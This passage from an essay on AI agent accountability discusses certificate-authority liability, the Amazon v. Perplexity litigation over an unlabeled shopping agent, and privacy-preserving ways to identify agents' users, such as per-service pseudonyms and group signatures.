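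Web certificate authorities generally limit their liability by contract, although Article 13 still applies to those established in the EU. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for Extended Validation certificates have allowed an authority to cap its liability at $2,000 per relying party for each certificate. Let's Encrypt's subscriber agreement disclaims liability as far as the law permits.

Suppose an authority gives an impostor an Extended Validation certificate in the supplier's name without checking any documents, and the customer pays the impostor $50,000. If the authority had capped its liability at the lowest permitted amount, the customer could recover at most $2,000. The customer could seek the full amount from a qualified provider in the EU, unless the certificate carried a limit. Neither rule would help if the impostor used a look-alike domain and the authority checked that domain correctly,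 because the authority would have done what it promised.

The EU regulation has no special category for AI agents. A qualified provider could certify the company seal the supplier uses to sign its agents' credentials. The provider would be answerable for having identified the supplier correctly, but not for anything the agents did.

Broader liability would give registrars a strong reason to check carefully, even though applicants pay them. It would also raise their prices and discourage informal vouching. A freight company might endorse a supplier it knows, but not if it had to cover a $50,000 loss.

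### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before any of these rules can apply, someone has to notice that an agent was involved. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon presumably knew whose accounts were in use, but it lacked a reliable sign that software was doing the shopping.

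Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's requests with a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

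On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. The user's browser communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only analysed screenshots and returned instructions. The court considered the assistant a tool and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for users to browse with AI. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

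Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected the company's latest attempt on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling concerned who "accesses" a computer under two particular laws, and it decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. It does not give agents a right to remain anonymous. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result might be different for an agent that contacts a shop directly from its operator's servers, as many agents do.

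Websites can also require identification in their terms of service, which the court left enforceable. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. LinkedIn's argument under the anti-hacking law failed at the Ninth Circuit, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages. To use this route against an agent's developer, a shop would have to show that the developer, and not only its users, had agreed to the terms.

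### What traceable agents reveal about their users

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and allows time for a job interview that their employer mustn't discover. Visits to airline websites would reveal much less. If several services could link the agent's requests, they could piece together the person's health, finances and plans, even though none of them needed all of it.

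Audit records make this worse, because they exist to connect events. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the information passed between organisations can reveal how large a task is and who took part in its earlier steps. They suggest several protections:

- The log stores only a hash of a conversation, and the text stays elsewhere.
- Only a chosen auditor can decrypt the number that links a task's records.
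- When a request leaves a company, a meaningless identifier replaces the list of earlier participants, and only that company can translate it back.
- Each service sees a different identifier for the same agent or user.

Some leaks remain. Even an entry with only a hash shows that an interaction took place at a certain time.

Suppose a vouching body gives each user a secret number *u* and calculates the user's pseudonym at a service *s* as

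*H*(*u*, *s*)

where *H* is a hash function. The airline and the hotel then see different pseudonyms and can't match them, unless they compare other details such as a passenger's name. The airline sees the same pseudonym each time, so it can block someone who repeatedly abuses its service. If a court orders the vouching body to identify a user, the vouching body computes *H*(*u*, *s*) for all its users until one matches.

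Some existing systems already let people withhold their names from the public. The eIDAS regulation allows a certificate for electronic signatures to show a pseudonym instead of the signer's name, as long as it is labeled as a pseudonym. Outsiders may need legal process to learn who bought a domain.

Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, let a service confirm that some member of a group signed a request without learning which one. A designated manager can identify the signer if necessary. In many versions, the service also can't tell whether two requests came from the same member. This improves privacy, but it means the service can't block an abusive member without the manager's help.

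With either method, users have to trust whoever can reveal their names, and a breach could expose everyone at once. The vouching body could divide the secret needed to reveal names among five organisations and require three to cooperate, so that no single dishonest employee could identify anyone. It would also have to keep its records long enough for a court to act, and a court in another country might have no power over it.

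Legal orders are also too slow and expensive for small losses. A hotel that loses $300 when an agent books a room by mistake is unlikely to go to court to find out who was behind the agent. It would be better off if the agent's operator identified itself, paid the claim and recovered the money from the user. The hotel would then never need to know who the user was.
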